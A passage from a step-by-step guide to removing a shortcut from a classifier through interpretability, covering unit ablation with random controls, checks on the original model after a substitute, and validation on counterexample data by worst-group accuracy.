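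5. Ablate the units judged irrelevant to the task, stating the replacement value, and ablate an equal number of random units as a control. Each set needs one run per test example. Then repeat the input test from step 3. If the output still responds to the feature, a redundant route probably remains, and the tracing has to continue. If accuracy falls sharply on examples without the shortcut, the ablated units were doing other work as well. When the trace used a substitute for part of the model, repeat the ablation in the original. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, removed features that produce hesitation words such as "wait" from a substitute model. Its responses became less than half as long, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the original model also shortened its responses, but slightly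 lowered its accuracy.

6. Confirm the repair on new data in which the shortcut and the correct answer come apart, such as biographies of male nurses, and report the worst group as well as the average. Collecting and labelling these examples may be the most expensive step. With 100 people in a group, a measured accuracy of 76% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so small improvements need larger groups. The repair is finished when the worst group reaches an accuracy that the owner set beforehand. If it doesn't, retrain the classifier without the ablated units and test it on examples that played no part in the repair.
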